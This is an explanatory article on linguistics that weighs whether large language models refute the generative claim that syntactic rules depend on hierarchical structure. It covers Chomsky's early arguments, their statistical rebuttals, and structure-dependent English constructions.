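# Do Large Language Models Refute the Claim That Syntax Depends on Hierarchical Structure?

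## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

Syntax is the part of grammar that governs how words combine into sentences. The sentence *She wore a blue striped suit* is a row of six words, but it is also a set of nested phrases: *a blue striped suit* is a unit inside *wore a blue striped suit*, which is a unit inside the whole sentence. The words in *blue striped suit* can be grouped in two ways. If *striped* goes with *suit* first and *blue* applies to the result, the suit is blue and has stripes of an unspecified colour. If *blue* goes with *striped* first, the stripes are blue and the cloth might be white. *Structures, Not Strings*, a 2015 review article by Everaert, Huybregts and colleagues, uses this sentence as a textbook case. Readers notice both meanings at once, although the words and their order are the same, so the difference must lie in the grouping.

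Since the 1950s, linguists in the tradition Noam Chomsky began have held that the rules of syntax apply to how words are grouped rather than to their linear order, and that statistics over word sequences cannot capture those rules. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly by predicting word sequences, and they write fluent, grammatical text. Some researchers conclude that the models refute Chomsky's tradition, while others answer that the models have nothing to do with human language. Much of this argument is misdirected because the tradition makes several claims, and a fact about language models can bear on one without affecting the others.

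### Strings, constituents and trees

A string is a sequence of words or symbols, defined only by their order. String statistics are frequencies and probabilities of words or short sequences, computed from that order alone. One example is how often *striped* follows *blue*.

A constituent is a group of words that behaves as one unit. One sign of a constituent is that it can move as a block. In *He gave me a book about the pope*, the words *the pope* can move to form *It is the pope he gave me a book about*, and *about the pope* can move to form *It is about the pope that he gave me a book*. The words *book about* can't move this way, although they are also adjacent. Hierarchical structure is the nesting of constituents inside larger constituents, and linguists usually draw it as a tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Linguistics* (2011) defines a tree as a set of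 points, called nodes, that stand for syntactic units. A line upward from a node means "is an immediate subpart of", and left-to-right order on the page stands for order in time.

Parentheses, like a drawing, can show how words are grouped. *A blue striped suit* can mean a blue suit with stripes, (a (blue (striped suit))), where *striped suit* is a constituent and *blue striped* is not. It can also mean a suit with blue stripes, (a ((blue striped) suit)). Portelance and Jasbi (2025), in *On the Compatibility of Generative AI and Generative Linguistics*, give the example *pancakes or bacon and eggs*. Under (pancakes or (bacon and eggs)), whoever picks pancakes gets no eggs, but under ((pancakes or bacon) and eggs), everyone gets eggs. A device that just adds each word after the last can produce the phrase but has only one description of it.

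Nesting also explains how a finite grammar can cover an unlimited number of phrases. Suppose a noun phrase consists of a determiner and a noun, optionally followed by a prepositional phrase, and a prepositional phrase consists of a preposition and a noun phrase. Because each kind of phrase can contain the other, these two rules produce *the man*, *the man from the team*, *a girlfriend of the man from the team*, and so on without end.

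Two grammars can produce the same strings but assign them different structures. Linguists call the set of strings that a grammar produces its weak generative capacity, and the set of structures that it assigns its strong generative capacity. Everaert and colleagues give two grammars that both produce *ab*, *aabb*, *aaabbb* and so on. One builds *aabb* as (a((ab)b)) and the other as ((a(ab))b), so *aab* is a constituent only under the second grammar. They argue that, for human language, a match on strings alone counts for very little. The visible output of a language model is a string, so anyone who wants to compare the model with a grammar also has to find a way to examine structure.

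Generative linguistics is the research tradition that describes a speaker's knowledge of language as an explicit system of rules or operations. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky defined a generative grammar as a set of rules that explicitly gives each sentence a structural description, without relying on an intelligent reader to fill in what the rules leave out. To "generate" a sentence in this sense is to assign it a structure, not to say it, and Chomsky warned that a grammar "is not a model for a speaker or a hearer".

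The warning rests on a distinction between competence, which is a speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance, which is the use of that knowledge. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, and speakers have limited memory, so Chomsky studied an ideal speaker who knows the language perfectly and never gets distracted. Similarly, someone who knows the rules of multiplication knows how to multiply two forty-digit numbers, but will probably get it wrong without paper. It is not obvious whether a language model belongs with competence or performance. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) considers whether the models are models of performance, of competence, or of how people acquire language. The answer affects what their successes and mistakes could prove.

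### How a language model learns

A language model assigns probabilities to strings. Nearly all current models are transformers, a type of neural network. Each is a very large formula containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights are random at the start of training, and so are the predictions.

Before training, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with the smallest units and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbours until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), for example, reports a vocabulary of 202,048 tokens. A token need not be a constituent, or even a meaningful part of a word.

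The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention compares the list at each position with the lists at earlier positions, gives each earlier list a score, and mixes information from them into the current list in proportion to the scores. Because the scores depend on what the tokens are, and not only on how near they are, a word fifty places back can have more influence than the previous word. After the last layer, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

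Suppose the training text contains *The stripes on the suit are blue*, and treat each word as one token. After *The stripes on the suit*, the correct answer is *are*. The text itself supplies the answer, so nobody has to label anything. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes the arrangement: the label at each position is the token that immediately follows, and no position has access to later text. The measure of error is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came:

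surprisal = −log₂ p(next token | all earlier tokens)

If the model gave *are* a probability of one quarter, the word's surprisal is 2 bits; at one half, it would be 1 bit. For each weight, the training program works out which small change would have lowered the surprisal and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this for many other stretches of text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call this stage pretraining in their standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*.

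Next-word prediction is older than these networks. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) traces it to the mathematicians Andrei Markov and Claude Shannon. Shannon used an n-gram model, which predicts the next word from only the n−1 words before it, using a table of counts. At the same point in the example, a three-word (trigram) model would have only *the suit* as context and would very likely favour *is*. The context would include *stripes* only if n were at least 5, and a longer phrase in the middle would require a still larger n.

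No one supplies a grammar in this procedure. The model gets no trees and no labels for nouns and verbs, and its training target is a string. The predictions that would score best on the training text are also string statistics, namely the proportions in which different tokens followed each exact stretch of text. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) focuses on these proportions. Most long stretches occur only once in the training text, and a new sentence does not occur there at all, so a model must generalize to be useful on new sentences.

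Many generalizations fit the same text. "The verb agrees with the main noun of the subject phrase" and "the verb agrees with the first noun in the sentence" both give *are* in the example above. But in *The tailor's stripes are blue*, the second rule would wrongly give *is*, because the first noun, *tailor*, is singular. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalization over another that fits its data equally well. Much of the dispute is about which biases people and networks have, and where they get them.

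"Trained only to predict text" is a slight simplification for commercial systems. Chatbots are trained further after pretraining, though *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the later data are often orders of magnitude smaller. The pretraining data for *Muse Glimmer 30B* included computer code, mathematics and images, and the network was also trained to match the probabilities of another model, Muse Spark. None of this amounts to giving the network a grammar of English, but code is full of explicit nesting, and McCoy (2026) suggests in *Not-So-Strange Love* that it might push a network towards formal structure.

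### Four claims

What people call the generative position on hierarchy contains at least four claims.

- The descriptive claim: the correct rules of human languages refer to hierarchical structure and not to positions in the string.
- The psychological claim: speakers' minds build hierarchical structure and, in the strong version, syntax and meaning have no access to linear order.
- The innateness claim: children prefer hierarchical rules because of a built-in, language-specific disposition.
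- The impossibility claim: a statistical learner trained on strings cannot acquire structure-dependent rules, meaning rules that refer to positions in hierarchical structure.

The four claims are easy to confuse because Everaert and colleagues assert versions of all of them within a few pages. They treat structure dependence as central to grammar. They write that linear order "is not available to the systems of syntax and semantics". They attribute the speed of children's learning to "innate, language-dedicated cognitive structures". They also write that applying statistical tools to huge collections of text "will not work" for one rare construction.

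The strong psychological claim belongs to Chomsky's later theory, where an operation called Merge combines two items by forming the set that contains them. A set has no order, so {read, that book} and {that book, read} are the same object. On this view, order comes in only when someone has to express the structure in speech or sign.

Suppose a program is trained on several million English sentences, given as strings. When tested on kinds of sentences that were not in its training text, it makes every verb agree with the main noun of the subject, however many other nouns come between them. This would refute the impossibility claim but not the descriptive claim. If anything, the success presupposes the descriptive claim, at least for English agreement, because the program learned a rule about phrases. Failure would not settle how to describe English either, because English speakers would still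 say *the stripes on the suit are* even if the program learned "agree with the nearest noun".

The psychological claim needs its own evidence. A hierarchical rule could describe speakers' judgments correctly without producing them, just as a planet's orbit is an ellipse whether or not anything in the planet computes ellipses. Chomsky thought it obvious that every speaker has internalized a generative grammar. Even if he was right, children might have learned that grammar from experience, in which case the psychological claim would be true and the innateness claim false. But the innateness claim assumes that children prefer hierarchical rules, so it would be hard to defend if people turned out to have no such rules in their heads.

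The impossibility claim is also a powerful premise for the poverty of the stimulus, the argument that children know things about their language that their input could not have taught them without innate guidance. If no learner could get hierarchical rules from strings, and strings were all that children had, then something inborn would have to supply what the strings could not. The imaginary program would remove that premise, so the argument would no longer prove its conclusion, though the conclusion might still be true. Children might have the disposition even though a different sort of learner can manage without it, and this is easier to believe if the program needed many more words than a child ever hears.

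The opposite mistake is to infer that a model trained on strings can represent only strings. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) object to this inference in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, pointing out that people learn language from sound, yet nobody infers that people can represent only sound.

### The parties

One side includes Chomsky and the biolinguists, who study language as a biological trait of humans. Johan Bolhuis, one of Chomsky's co-authors on the 2015 review, has since written with colleagues that language models are "useless for linguistics". Other critics focus on learning. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, stress that people acquire language from several orders of magnitude less data than the models do. Katzir, in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, rejects the idea that the models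 are better theories of human language than those of generative linguistics.

Both were replying to the psychologist Steven Piantadosi, whose paper *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2024) was circulating in manuscript by 2023. Piantadosi argues against Chomsky's approach but grants that the models appear to represent hierarchy. He objects to the claim of innateness and to the methods that generative linguists thought a science of language required.

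Researchers with intermediate positions also disagree with each other. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) think that the models do not replace linguistic theory but do support usage-based theories, in which grammatical structure emerges from patterns of use. McCoy replies that researchers can also build generative theories into a network, so the success of language models does not support only usage-based theories. Portelance and Jasbi move further towards Chomsky by counting the models as generative grammars in his original formal sense.

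Researchers disagree even about where the middle of the debate lies. Jonathan Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz call Futrell and Mahowald's centrism "an illusion" in a commentary that Futrell and Mahowald themselves quote.

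## Chomsky's early arguments against string statistics

The impossibility claim goes back to work that Chomsky published in 1956 and 1957, which critics of language models still cite as a settled result. That work contains two separate arguments. The first is mathematical and does not involve probability. It concerns how much memory a device needs to produce nested sentences, and it holds, given an idealization that Chomsky stated openly. The second concerns probability and depends on an assumption about how a statistical model must treat a sentence that is missing from its data. This argument fails in the form he gave it, though a weaker point survives.

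### Nesting and memory

The mathematical argument is about finite-state grammars. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky describes such a grammar as a machine with a finite number of internal states, which produces one word each time it moves from one state to the next. The current state is the machine's only memory. A machine for *the man comes* and *the men come* needs different states after *man* and *men*, because *comes* must follow one and *come* the other. If it also has a loop that adds *old*, it can produce *the old man comes*, *the old old man comes* and so on, so even a tiny machine can produce infinitely many sentences.

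Finite-state grammars can also enforce some dependencies over any distance, which n-gram models can't. *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956), where Chomsky first published much of this material, includes a three-state machine that produces *aba*, *abba*, *abbba* and *cbc*, *cbbc*, *cbbbc*, but never a string that starts with *a* and ends with *c*. The machine enters one state after an initial *a* and another after an initial *c*, and it stays in that state however many *b*s follow. An n-gram model has no record of the first letter once the *b*s fill its window.

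Nesting does. Chomsky's examples were *if … then* and *either … or*. The clause between *if* and *then* can itself be an *either … or* sentence, which can contain another *if … then* sentence, and so on:

*If either if it rains, then the match stops, or the umpire goes home, then everyone gets a refund.*

This sentence is horrible English, but a patient reader can group it as (if (either (if it rains, then the match stops), or the umpire goes home), then everyone gets a refund) and say under what conditions it would be true. Chomsky admitted that such sentences are strange but saw no reason to exclude them, because the processes that form them are among the simplest in English.

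After *it rains*, three pairs are open, and they have to close in reverse order. Each opening word is either *if* or *either*, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible openings, and each one requires a different ending:

| Opening words | Closing words required |
|---|---|
| if, if, if | then, then, then |
| if, if, either | or, then, then |
| if, either, if | then, or, then |
| if, either, either | or, or, then |
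| either, if, if | then, then, or |
| either, if, either | or, then, or |
| either, either, if | then, or, or |
| either, either, either | or, or, or |

A machine needs at least eight states to produce all eight sentences without also producing ungrammatical mixtures of them. If it had only seven, then in at least two of the sentences it would be in the same state just after *it rains*. The state is the machine's only memory, so it could begin one of those two sentences and finish with the ending of the other, which would be ungrammatical.

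The same reasoning works for any number of pairs. In a short report, *On the Limits of Finite-State Description* (1956), Chomsky says two positions in a sentence are dependent if changing the word at the first makes the sentence ungrammatical and a suitable change at the second repairs it. In *If it rains, then we leave*, changing *if* to *either* makes the sentence ungrammatical, and changing *then* to *or* repairs it. If a sentence has m such dependencies, and all the opening words come before all the closing words, the machine needs at least 2^m states. Any given machine has a fixed number of states, which limits the m it can handle. If English has no limit on m, no finite-state grammar can produce all the sentences of English and nothing else.

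The argument idealizes English by setting no limit on nesting. Nobody nests twenty conditionals, and Chomsky conceded that English would be a finite-state language if nesting had a maximum depth, or if sentences had a maximum length of a million words. With a length limit, a plain list of sentences would be a finite-state grammar, though a useless one. The argument also treats pairings such as *if*...*then* as strict, but speakers often leave out *then*.

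Chomsky's defence was that a limit would make the grammar worse without making it any more accurate about how sentences are built. The numbers bear him out. Three open pairs require 8 states, ten require 1,024, and twenty require more than a million. Compare the "mirror-image" language, which consists of strings such as *abba* and *aabbaa*, where the second half repeats the first half backwards. It has the same kind of nesting, and a grammar that builds phrases inside phrases needs only four rules for it:

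Z → aZa  Z → bZb  Z → aa  Z → bb

These rules cover every depth. Chomsky assumed that languages are infinite because this makes them simpler to describe, not because he thought anyone could produce arbitrarily long sentences.

Kornai does not accept the idealization, and argues in *Natural Languages and the Chomsky Hierarchy* that the strings of natural languages do form finite-state sets. He argues this partly on grounds of parsimony and partly from a model of neurons, and derives upper bounds on the number of states. Miller and Chomsky (1963) had already granted some of this in *Finitary Models of Language Users*. They wrote that no device with bounded memory can produce all and only the grammatical sentences of a language, and presumed that people are such devices. So the disagreement is mostly about whether a grammar should describe competence or performance.

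Even if one accepts the idealization, the argument establishes less than people often take from it. It isn't about learning or statistics. Chomsky mentions that one can attach a probability to each of the machine's transitions, but he sets this aside because the problem is the number of states, which probabilities don't change. Nor does the argument show by itself that grammatical rules refer to constituents. *Three Models* has a better argument for that, similar to the one about the blue striped suit. In *They are flying planes*, *they* can be pilots or aircraft, but a finite-state grammar has no independent reason to produce the sentence in two ways. Lightfoot, in an introduction to the second edition of *Syntactic Structures*, writes that structures were the goal all along, and that the material on string-generating machines came from notes for undergraduate classes.

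### Colorless green ideas

By the 1950s, information theorists were making imitation English from tables of word sequences. Miller and Chomsky reprint a sample, based on the frequencies of three-word sequences, that begins "family was large dark animal came roaring down the middle of my friends". Each group of three words is plausible, but the whole is not a sentence. The output looks more like English with longer sequences, and some people hoped to build a theory of grammar this way.

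Chomsky replied with two strings, *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously* and the same words in reverse order, *Furiously sleep ideas green colorless*. Both are nonsense, but only the first is grammatical.

1. Neither string, nor any part of either, has ever occurred in English discourse.
2. A statistical model can judge a string only by how often the string or its parts have occurred.
3. So any statistical model must treat the two strings as equally "remote" from English.
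4. English speakers do not treat them alike. They read the first with normal sentence intonation and the second like a list of unrelated words, and they learn and remember the first more easily.
5. So being grammatical is not the same as being statistically close to English.

Premise 1 is shaky. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, the computer scientist Peter Norvig accepts that neither sentence had appeared in print before 1955, but says that every pair of adjacent words in them had. This doesn't matter much, since Chomsky could have made the same argument with rarer words.

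The mistake is in premise 2, which, as Pereira (2000) points out in *Formal grammar and information theory*, assumes that a model must give zero probability to whatever is absent from its data. That is true if the model's probabilities are just the observed proportions. But such a model fits the accidents of its sample and predicts badly on new text, so statisticians "smooth" their estimates by reserving some probability for unseen events. One of the first smoothing methods, developed by Turing and Good, appeared in 1953, four years before *Syntactic Structures*. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) explains the error differently, arguing that unseen sentences all get the same probability only if the model counts whole sentences as its units.

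Pereira then built a model to make the point. It predicts each word from the previous word alone, but by way of a hidden class:

P(w₂ | w₁) = Σ_c P(w₂ | c) · P(c | w₁)

Here w₁ is the previous word, w₂ is the next word, and the sum runs over all classes c. The model gives the probability that w₁ leads to a word of class c, then the probability that a word of that class is w₂.

Suppose *green ideas* never occurs in the training text. *Green* often comes before *doors*, *fields* and *apples*, and *ideas* appears in many of the same places as those words, so the model may put all four in one class. To use invented numbers, if a word from that class follows *green* half the time, and *ideas* makes up a thousandth of the class, then *ideas* has a probability of 0.0005 after *green*. The reversed string contains *ideas green* instead. If a word from the class of *green* follows *ideas* only 2 per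 cent of the time, and *green* makes up 0.2 per cent of that class, then *green* has a probability of 0.00004 after *ideas*. The first order is 12.5 times as probable for this pair. A five-word string has four pairs, and four advantages of that size multiply to about 24,000.

Pereira's model had 16 classes and learned from newspaper text that didn't mark which words were nouns. The training method, expectation–maximization, starts from a rough guess at the class probabilities, works out how much each class would contribute to each observed word pair, re-estimates the probabilities from those contributions, and repeats. The trained model gave *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously* a probability about 200,000 times higher than the reversed string. The classes also make learning easier because there are fewer probabilities to estimate. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a full table of word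 pairs has 100 million entries, while a model with 16 classes has about 320,000.

Chomsky's sentence is so famous that it might have appeared in the newspapers, so Norvig repeated the test with books published between 1800 and 1954. He used a cruder model that had smoothing but no classes, and the grammatical order was still about 10,000 times more probable. Step 3 is therefore false, and hidden classes aren't needed to show this.

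These results cover only one sentence and its reversal, so they do not refute Chomsky's broader claim. He wrote that if all strings of a given length were ranked by how closely they approximate English, grammatical and ungrammatical strings would be scattered throughout the list. A model based only on neighbouring words could easily assign a higher probability to *the man who met us are here*, which consists of common words in mostly common pairs, than to *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously*. A string's probability depends on its length, how rare its words are and how much sense it makes, as well as on whether it is grammatical. Later tests of neural models, including those that use nonsense sentences, therefore compare strings that match in every respect except grammaticality.

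Hidden classes don't supply hierarchy either. In *The stripes on the suit are blue*, Pereira's model predicts the verb from *suit* alone, so, like a trigram model, it can't use the plural *stripes*. Its memory is shorter than that of Chomsky's three-state machine, which can carry one fact across any distance. The model groups similar words in the vocabulary, such as *ideas* and *doors*, but it doesn't group the words of a sentence into units such as *colorless green ideas*.

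Chomsky partly anticipated this approach in a footnote in *Syntactic Structures*, which gives two kinds of counterexample to models based on sequences of word classes. The first is a string of adjectives before *house* that is longer than any string of adjectives anyone has produced before. Pereira's model can handle this because it only has to encode that one adjective can follow another. The second, which Pereira's model can't handle, is a string like *the man who … are here*, with a verb phrase of any length in the gap. For any n, the gap can be long enough that the first n words could begin a sentence and the last n words could end one, although the whole string is ungrammatical.

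Pereira acknowledged that linguists had a substantive reason to ignore the earlier statistical models, which "failed to capture the productive, recursive nature of linguistic events". Hierarchical grammars with probabilities attached to their rules did better, but the successful ones learned from sentences that already came with a correct syntactic analysis, which children don't get. In 2000, the model that learned from plain strings still had no hierarchy.

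### What Chomsky conceded

*Syntactic Structures* is less hostile to statistics than its reputation suggests. Chomsky wrote that, once we have a language's grammar, developing probabilistic models of its use "can be quite rewarding". He also declined to argue that a more elaborate relation between statistical and syntactic structure was "unthinkable", though he said every proposal he knew of had obvious flaws. This left open the possibility that someone could produce a better model.

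Chomsky was harsher in 1969, when he called the notion of the probability of a sentence "entirely useless" under any known interpretation. By then, his 1957 argument had already influenced research. Lee, in *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that*, lists it among the reasons researchers turned from learning from data to rules written by experts, along with a lack of computing power and some negative results about machine learning.

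### A billion parameters in a childhood

Miller and Chomsky added an objection about learning. Their example was a sentence that begins *The people who called and wanted to rent your house* and has six more words before the verb *are*. The verb is the seventeenth word and must agree with the second, *people*, so an n-gram model would need at least 15 words of context. Even a vocabulary of only 1,000 words gives 1,000^15, or 10^45, possible contexts, far too many to estimate probabilities for.

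They then made the problem easier by supposing that a learner tracks categories of words instead of individual words, and that only about four categories can follow at any point. That leaves 4^15, or roughly a billion, contexts. But they wrote that a childhood lasts only about 10^8 seconds (a little over three years), so nobody could seriously propose that a child learns a billion values in that time.

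Piantadosi treats this as a remark about statistical learning in general, made in a discussion with Norvig, and replies that the argument must be wrong because it would also rule out brains. People have 80 billion neurons with thousands of connections each, and the genome, with 3 billion base pairs, is too small to specify all those connections. More usefully, he points out that a network's parameters are not independent, so one subject–verb–object sentence can shift millions of them at once. Nor does each parameter need one exact value, and spare parameters may help by giving the learning process more ways to avoid getting stuck. Norvig similarly answers that nobody thinks a learner sets the parameters one by one.

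The remark actually dates from 1963 and works against its narrower target, models that use a table of contexts. Every entry in such a table needs its own observations, because seeing *the people who called … are* leaves the entry for *the people who phoned … are* unchanged. A network has no such table, so its number of parameters does not show how much text it has to read. The comparison with neurons is a weaker reply, since brain development may fix many connections without any help from language. Neither reply shows that a network can learn a language from as little speech as a child hears, and that question stays open however one counts the parameters.

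### The argument today

Critics of language models often combine these old arguments into one. Futrell and Mahowald call the result the "String Statistics Strawman" and reconstruct it in four steps:

1. Language is a formal system that generates sentences from structural representations.
2. Language models, like Markov models, are statistical models that learn from surface strings.
3. Chomsky established in 1957 that the statistics of surface strings are not enough to characterize such a system.
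4. Therefore, language models do not model language in this sense.

A Markov model, in its simplest form, predicts the next item from the current one, and n-gram models extend the idea to longer contexts.

In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) write that the models "analyse externalized—'flattened'—strings of words" and that, as such, "they are not new". They compare the models with Markov's 1913 study of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, which classified 20,000 successive letters as vowels or consonants. According to the figures that Miller and Chomsky reprint, 43 per cent of the letters were vowels, but the proportion was 66 per cent after a consonant and 13 per cent after a vowel. Bolhuis and colleagues write that the probabilistic nature of language models is "in complete contrast" to the recursive function by which the human mind builds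 hierarchical structures.

That contrast is false as a general statement about probability. If each of the four rules for the mirror-image language has a probability of one quarter, the string *abba* has a probability of 1/16, because producing it takes two rules, Z → aZa and then Z → bb. The string *aabbaa* takes three rules, so its probability is 1/64. The string *abab* has a probability of zero because no sequence of rules produces it. This grammar is probabilistic, recursive and hierarchical, and no finite-state grammar can generate its language. Futrell and Mahowald make the same point with probabilistic versions of the grammars that linguists use, including one based on Chomsky's later theory.

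So premise 3 is true only if "the statistics of surface strings" means what it meant in 1957. Chomsky's results covered finite-state grammars and tables of word sequences. Norvig also replies that the criticism is correct but applies to Markov chains, not to probabilistic models in general. The argument still needs evidence that language models share the particular weakness of Markov chains, and the fact that both predict words using probabilities doesn't show that they do.

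For a related reason, a model trained on strings need not represent only strings. Training rewards good predictions but doesn't specify how the model should make them. Pereira's model learned word classes from newspaper text that didn't label them, because the classes helped it predict words. If phrases also help predict words, a model with enough capacity might learn to represent phrases.

Chomsky's counting argument also applies to devices that succeed. Any device that correctly completes all eight openings in the table, without mixing up their endings, must have at least eight distinguishable internal states after *it rains*, whatever data it learned from. Those states amount to a record of which pairs are open and in what order, which is more than a record of which words tend to be neighbours.

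A defender of Bolhuis and colleagues could reply that eight internal conditions are not a tree. A network could have something like a separate entry for each of the eight cases, with no general procedure, and it would then fail at a depth absent from its training data. Futrell and Mahowald accept that whether trained models do better is an empirical question, separate from the mathematical question of whether a transformer could in principle. People also fail at deep nesting, but they can usually get further with pencil and paper, as they do with forty-digit multiplication.

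The defender can also keep the weaker claim in Chomsky's 1957 argument, that being grammatical is not the same as being probable. Pereira and Norvig showed that a statistical model can rank a grammatical string above an ungrammatical one, but they did not show that the two properties are the same, and the scattered ranking suggests that they aren't. A language model's probabilities could therefore be good evidence about grammar without being a grammar.

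Finally, Bolhuis and colleagues make three arguments that do not depend on the four steps. They say that the models need enormous amounts of training, that children, unlike the models, pass through stages in which they use structures that adults don't, and that the models learn impossible languages as readily as real ones. If these claims are true, they count against language models as theories of the human mind, even if the models represent hierarchy perfectly. But Bolhuis and colleagues also conclude that a language model "in its current probabilistic form" can never be like the human language faculty. To justify "never", they need the claim that probability excludes recursion, which the mirror-image grammar shows to be false.

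## Rules that refer to structure and not to word order

The mirror-image language is hierarchical by definition, but linguists have to discover what the rules of English refer to. They state a linear and a structure-dependent version of a rule, then look for a sentence where the two give different results. The linear version refers only to positions in the string, such as "the first *is*" or "the next word", while the structure-dependent version refers to positions in the hierarchical structure, such as "the *is* of the main clause". Both versions usually give the same result in short sentences, so the useful sentences tend to have one clause inside another.

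### Four constructions

The best-known case is the yes–no question. *The accordion is out in the rain* becomes *Is the accordion out in the rain?* A linear rule, "move the first *is* to the front", and a structural rule, "move the *is* of the main clause to the front", describe this change equally well. They give different results for *The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain*, because the first *is* belongs to the subject. The linear rule produces the ungrammatical *Is the accordion that being repaired is out in the rain?*, while the structural rule produces the correct question, *Is the accordion that is being repaired out in the rain?*

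Other linear rules fail on other sentences. "Move the last *is*" works for the sentence about the repaired accordion, but it turns *The accordion is in the box that is out in the rain* into *Is the accordion is in the box that out in the rain?* "Move the first *is* that doesn't directly follow *that*" gets both sentences right but fails on *The accordion that Ann is repairing is out in the rain*. Someone could keep adding patches, but a subject can contain any number of clauses, so a rule that always found the end of the subject would have to keep track of nesting, which would make it a structural rule.

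"Move" is only a convenient description. In an MIT News Q&A about his new textbook, the cognitive scientist Edward Gibson rejects rules that move words and proposes instead that some words have two versions, which connect differently to the rest of the sentence. This account still needs a rule for which *is* takes its question version, and the rule must still pick the *is* in the main clause.

The word *anybody* provides another test, because it generally needs a negation. Everaert and colleagues compare three sentences:

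1. *The book I bought did not appeal to anybody.* (grammatical)
2. *The book I bought appealed to anybody.* (ungrammatical)
3. *The book I did not buy appealed to anybody.* (ungrammatical)

The linear rule "*anybody* must come after *not*" gets the first two right but wrongly accepts the third. It also doesn't work for Japanese, where the corresponding word comes before the negation. In *Taroo-wa nani-mo tabe-nakat-ta*, "Taro didn't eat anything", *nani-mo* is "anything" and *nakat* is the negation.

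The structural rule is that the negation must c-command *anybody*. One position c-commands another if neither contains the other and every constituent that contains the first also contains the second. The first sentence has the grouping ((the book I bought) (did not (appeal to anybody))). The constituents that contain *not* are the predicate and the whole sentence, and both also contain *anybody*, so the condition holds. The third sentence has the grouping ((the book (I did not buy)) (appealed to anybody)). The clause *I did not buy* contains *not* but not *anybody*, so the condition fails.

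Parasitic gaps are much rarer. A gap is a place where listeners understand a phrase that the speaker doesn't pronounce. *Guess which politician your interest in clearly appeals to* has one gap after *in* and another after *to*. If the politician is Jane, your interest in Jane clearly appeals to Jane. Linguists call the first gap parasitic because it can't occur without the second, which they call the real gap. *Guess which politician your interest in Jane clearly appeals to* has only the real gap and is grammatical, but *Guess which politician your interest in clearly appeals to Jane* has only the first gap and is ungrammatical.

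In the table, P marks the parasitic gap and R marks the real one.

| Sentence | Order of gaps | Does R c-command P? | Grammatical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess which politician your interest in (P) clearly appeals to (R) | P, R | No | Yes |
| Who did you talk to (R) without recognizing (P)? | R, P | No | Yes |
| Guess which politician (R) clearly loves your interest in (P) | R, P | Yes | No |

The last two sentences have their gaps in the same order, but only one is grammatical, so a rule based only on which gap comes first can't distinguish them. The rule that the real gap must not c-command the parasitic gap correctly classifies all three sentences. In the last sentence, the real gap is the subject, so every constituent that contains it also contains the rest of the clause. In the second sentence, the real gap is inside *talk to*, which does not contain *without recognizing*.

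Many readers will find all these sentences awkward, but the contrast between them is what counts. Everaert and colleagues report that parasitic gaps almost never appear in records of speech and writing, and that theorists predicted their properties before studying them closely. They also suggest that the same conditions explain an old puzzle in Dutch, where a single weak pronoun can fill two gaps. *Ik ben er speciaal voor naar toe vertrokken* means roughly "I went there especially for it", with one *er* meaning both "there" and "it".

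The fourth construction is the contraction of *want to* to *wanna*. *Who do you want to persuade?* can become *Who do you wanna persuade?*, so a plausible linear rule is "contract *want* and *to* whenever they are adjacent". The rule wrongly allows *Who do you wanna persuade the biologist?* It also wrongly allows *wanna* in *We expect parents who want to long for luxury*, where *want* means "be needy" and we expect such parents to long for luxury.

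According to Everaert and colleagues, *who* in the biologist sentence starts out between *want* and *to*, where *my colleague* is in *I want my colleague to persuade the biologist*. An unpronounced copy stays there and blocks the contraction. In the other sentence, *want* does not c-command *to* because *want* is inside the subject, *parents who want*.

The unpronounced copy is the more doubtful part. Another possible rule is that *wanna* is allowed only when the words after *to* express what the person wants to do. This rule excludes both bad sentences without assuming any silent words, but it still refers to how the words are connected and not only to whether they are adjacent. Adjacency also matters, since nobody contracts *want my colleague to*.

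### Merge and the stronger claim

These constructions are good evidence for the descriptive claim. Everaert and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion, the strong version of the psychological claim. They base it partly on Merge, the set-forming operation.

Merge can join two separate items, or combine an item with something it is already part of. For example, it can take *which book* from inside the nested set *John read which book* and form {which book, John read which book}, which contains two copies of *which book*. Speakers pronounce only the higher copy, which gives *(Guess) which book John read*, but both copies contribute to the meaning, "for which book x, John read the book x". A gap is a copy that speakers leave unpronounced. So a single operation builds nested phrases and explains why people hear a phrase in one place and understand it in another.

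Collins and Seely (2026), in *Labeling Without Labels*, reduce the operation Merge to its simplest form, Merge(X, Y) = {X, Y}. Merge does not label the result as a noun phrase or a verb phrase. Other parts of the mind get that information by searching the set for features of the words.

Merge also leaves word order to a later step that can differ between languages. The English sentence *Mary eats an apple* has the order "Mary apple eats" in Japanese.

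Everaert and colleagues accept that pronunciation depends on both structure and order. *Kitchen towel rack* means a rack for kitchen towels when the main stress is on *kitchen*, and a towel rack in the kitchen when the main stress is on *towel*. Their rule is to stress the first part of a compound unless the second part is itself a compound. In ((kitchen towel) rack), the second part is a single word, so the stress goes to *kitchen towel* and, by the same rule, to *kitchen*. In (kitchen (towel rack)), the second part is a compound, so the stress goes to *towel rack* and, by the same rule, to *towel*. A rule that always stressed the first noun would give both meanings the same pronunciation, so the rule has to refer to structure. It also refers to order, because it distinguishes the first part from the second.

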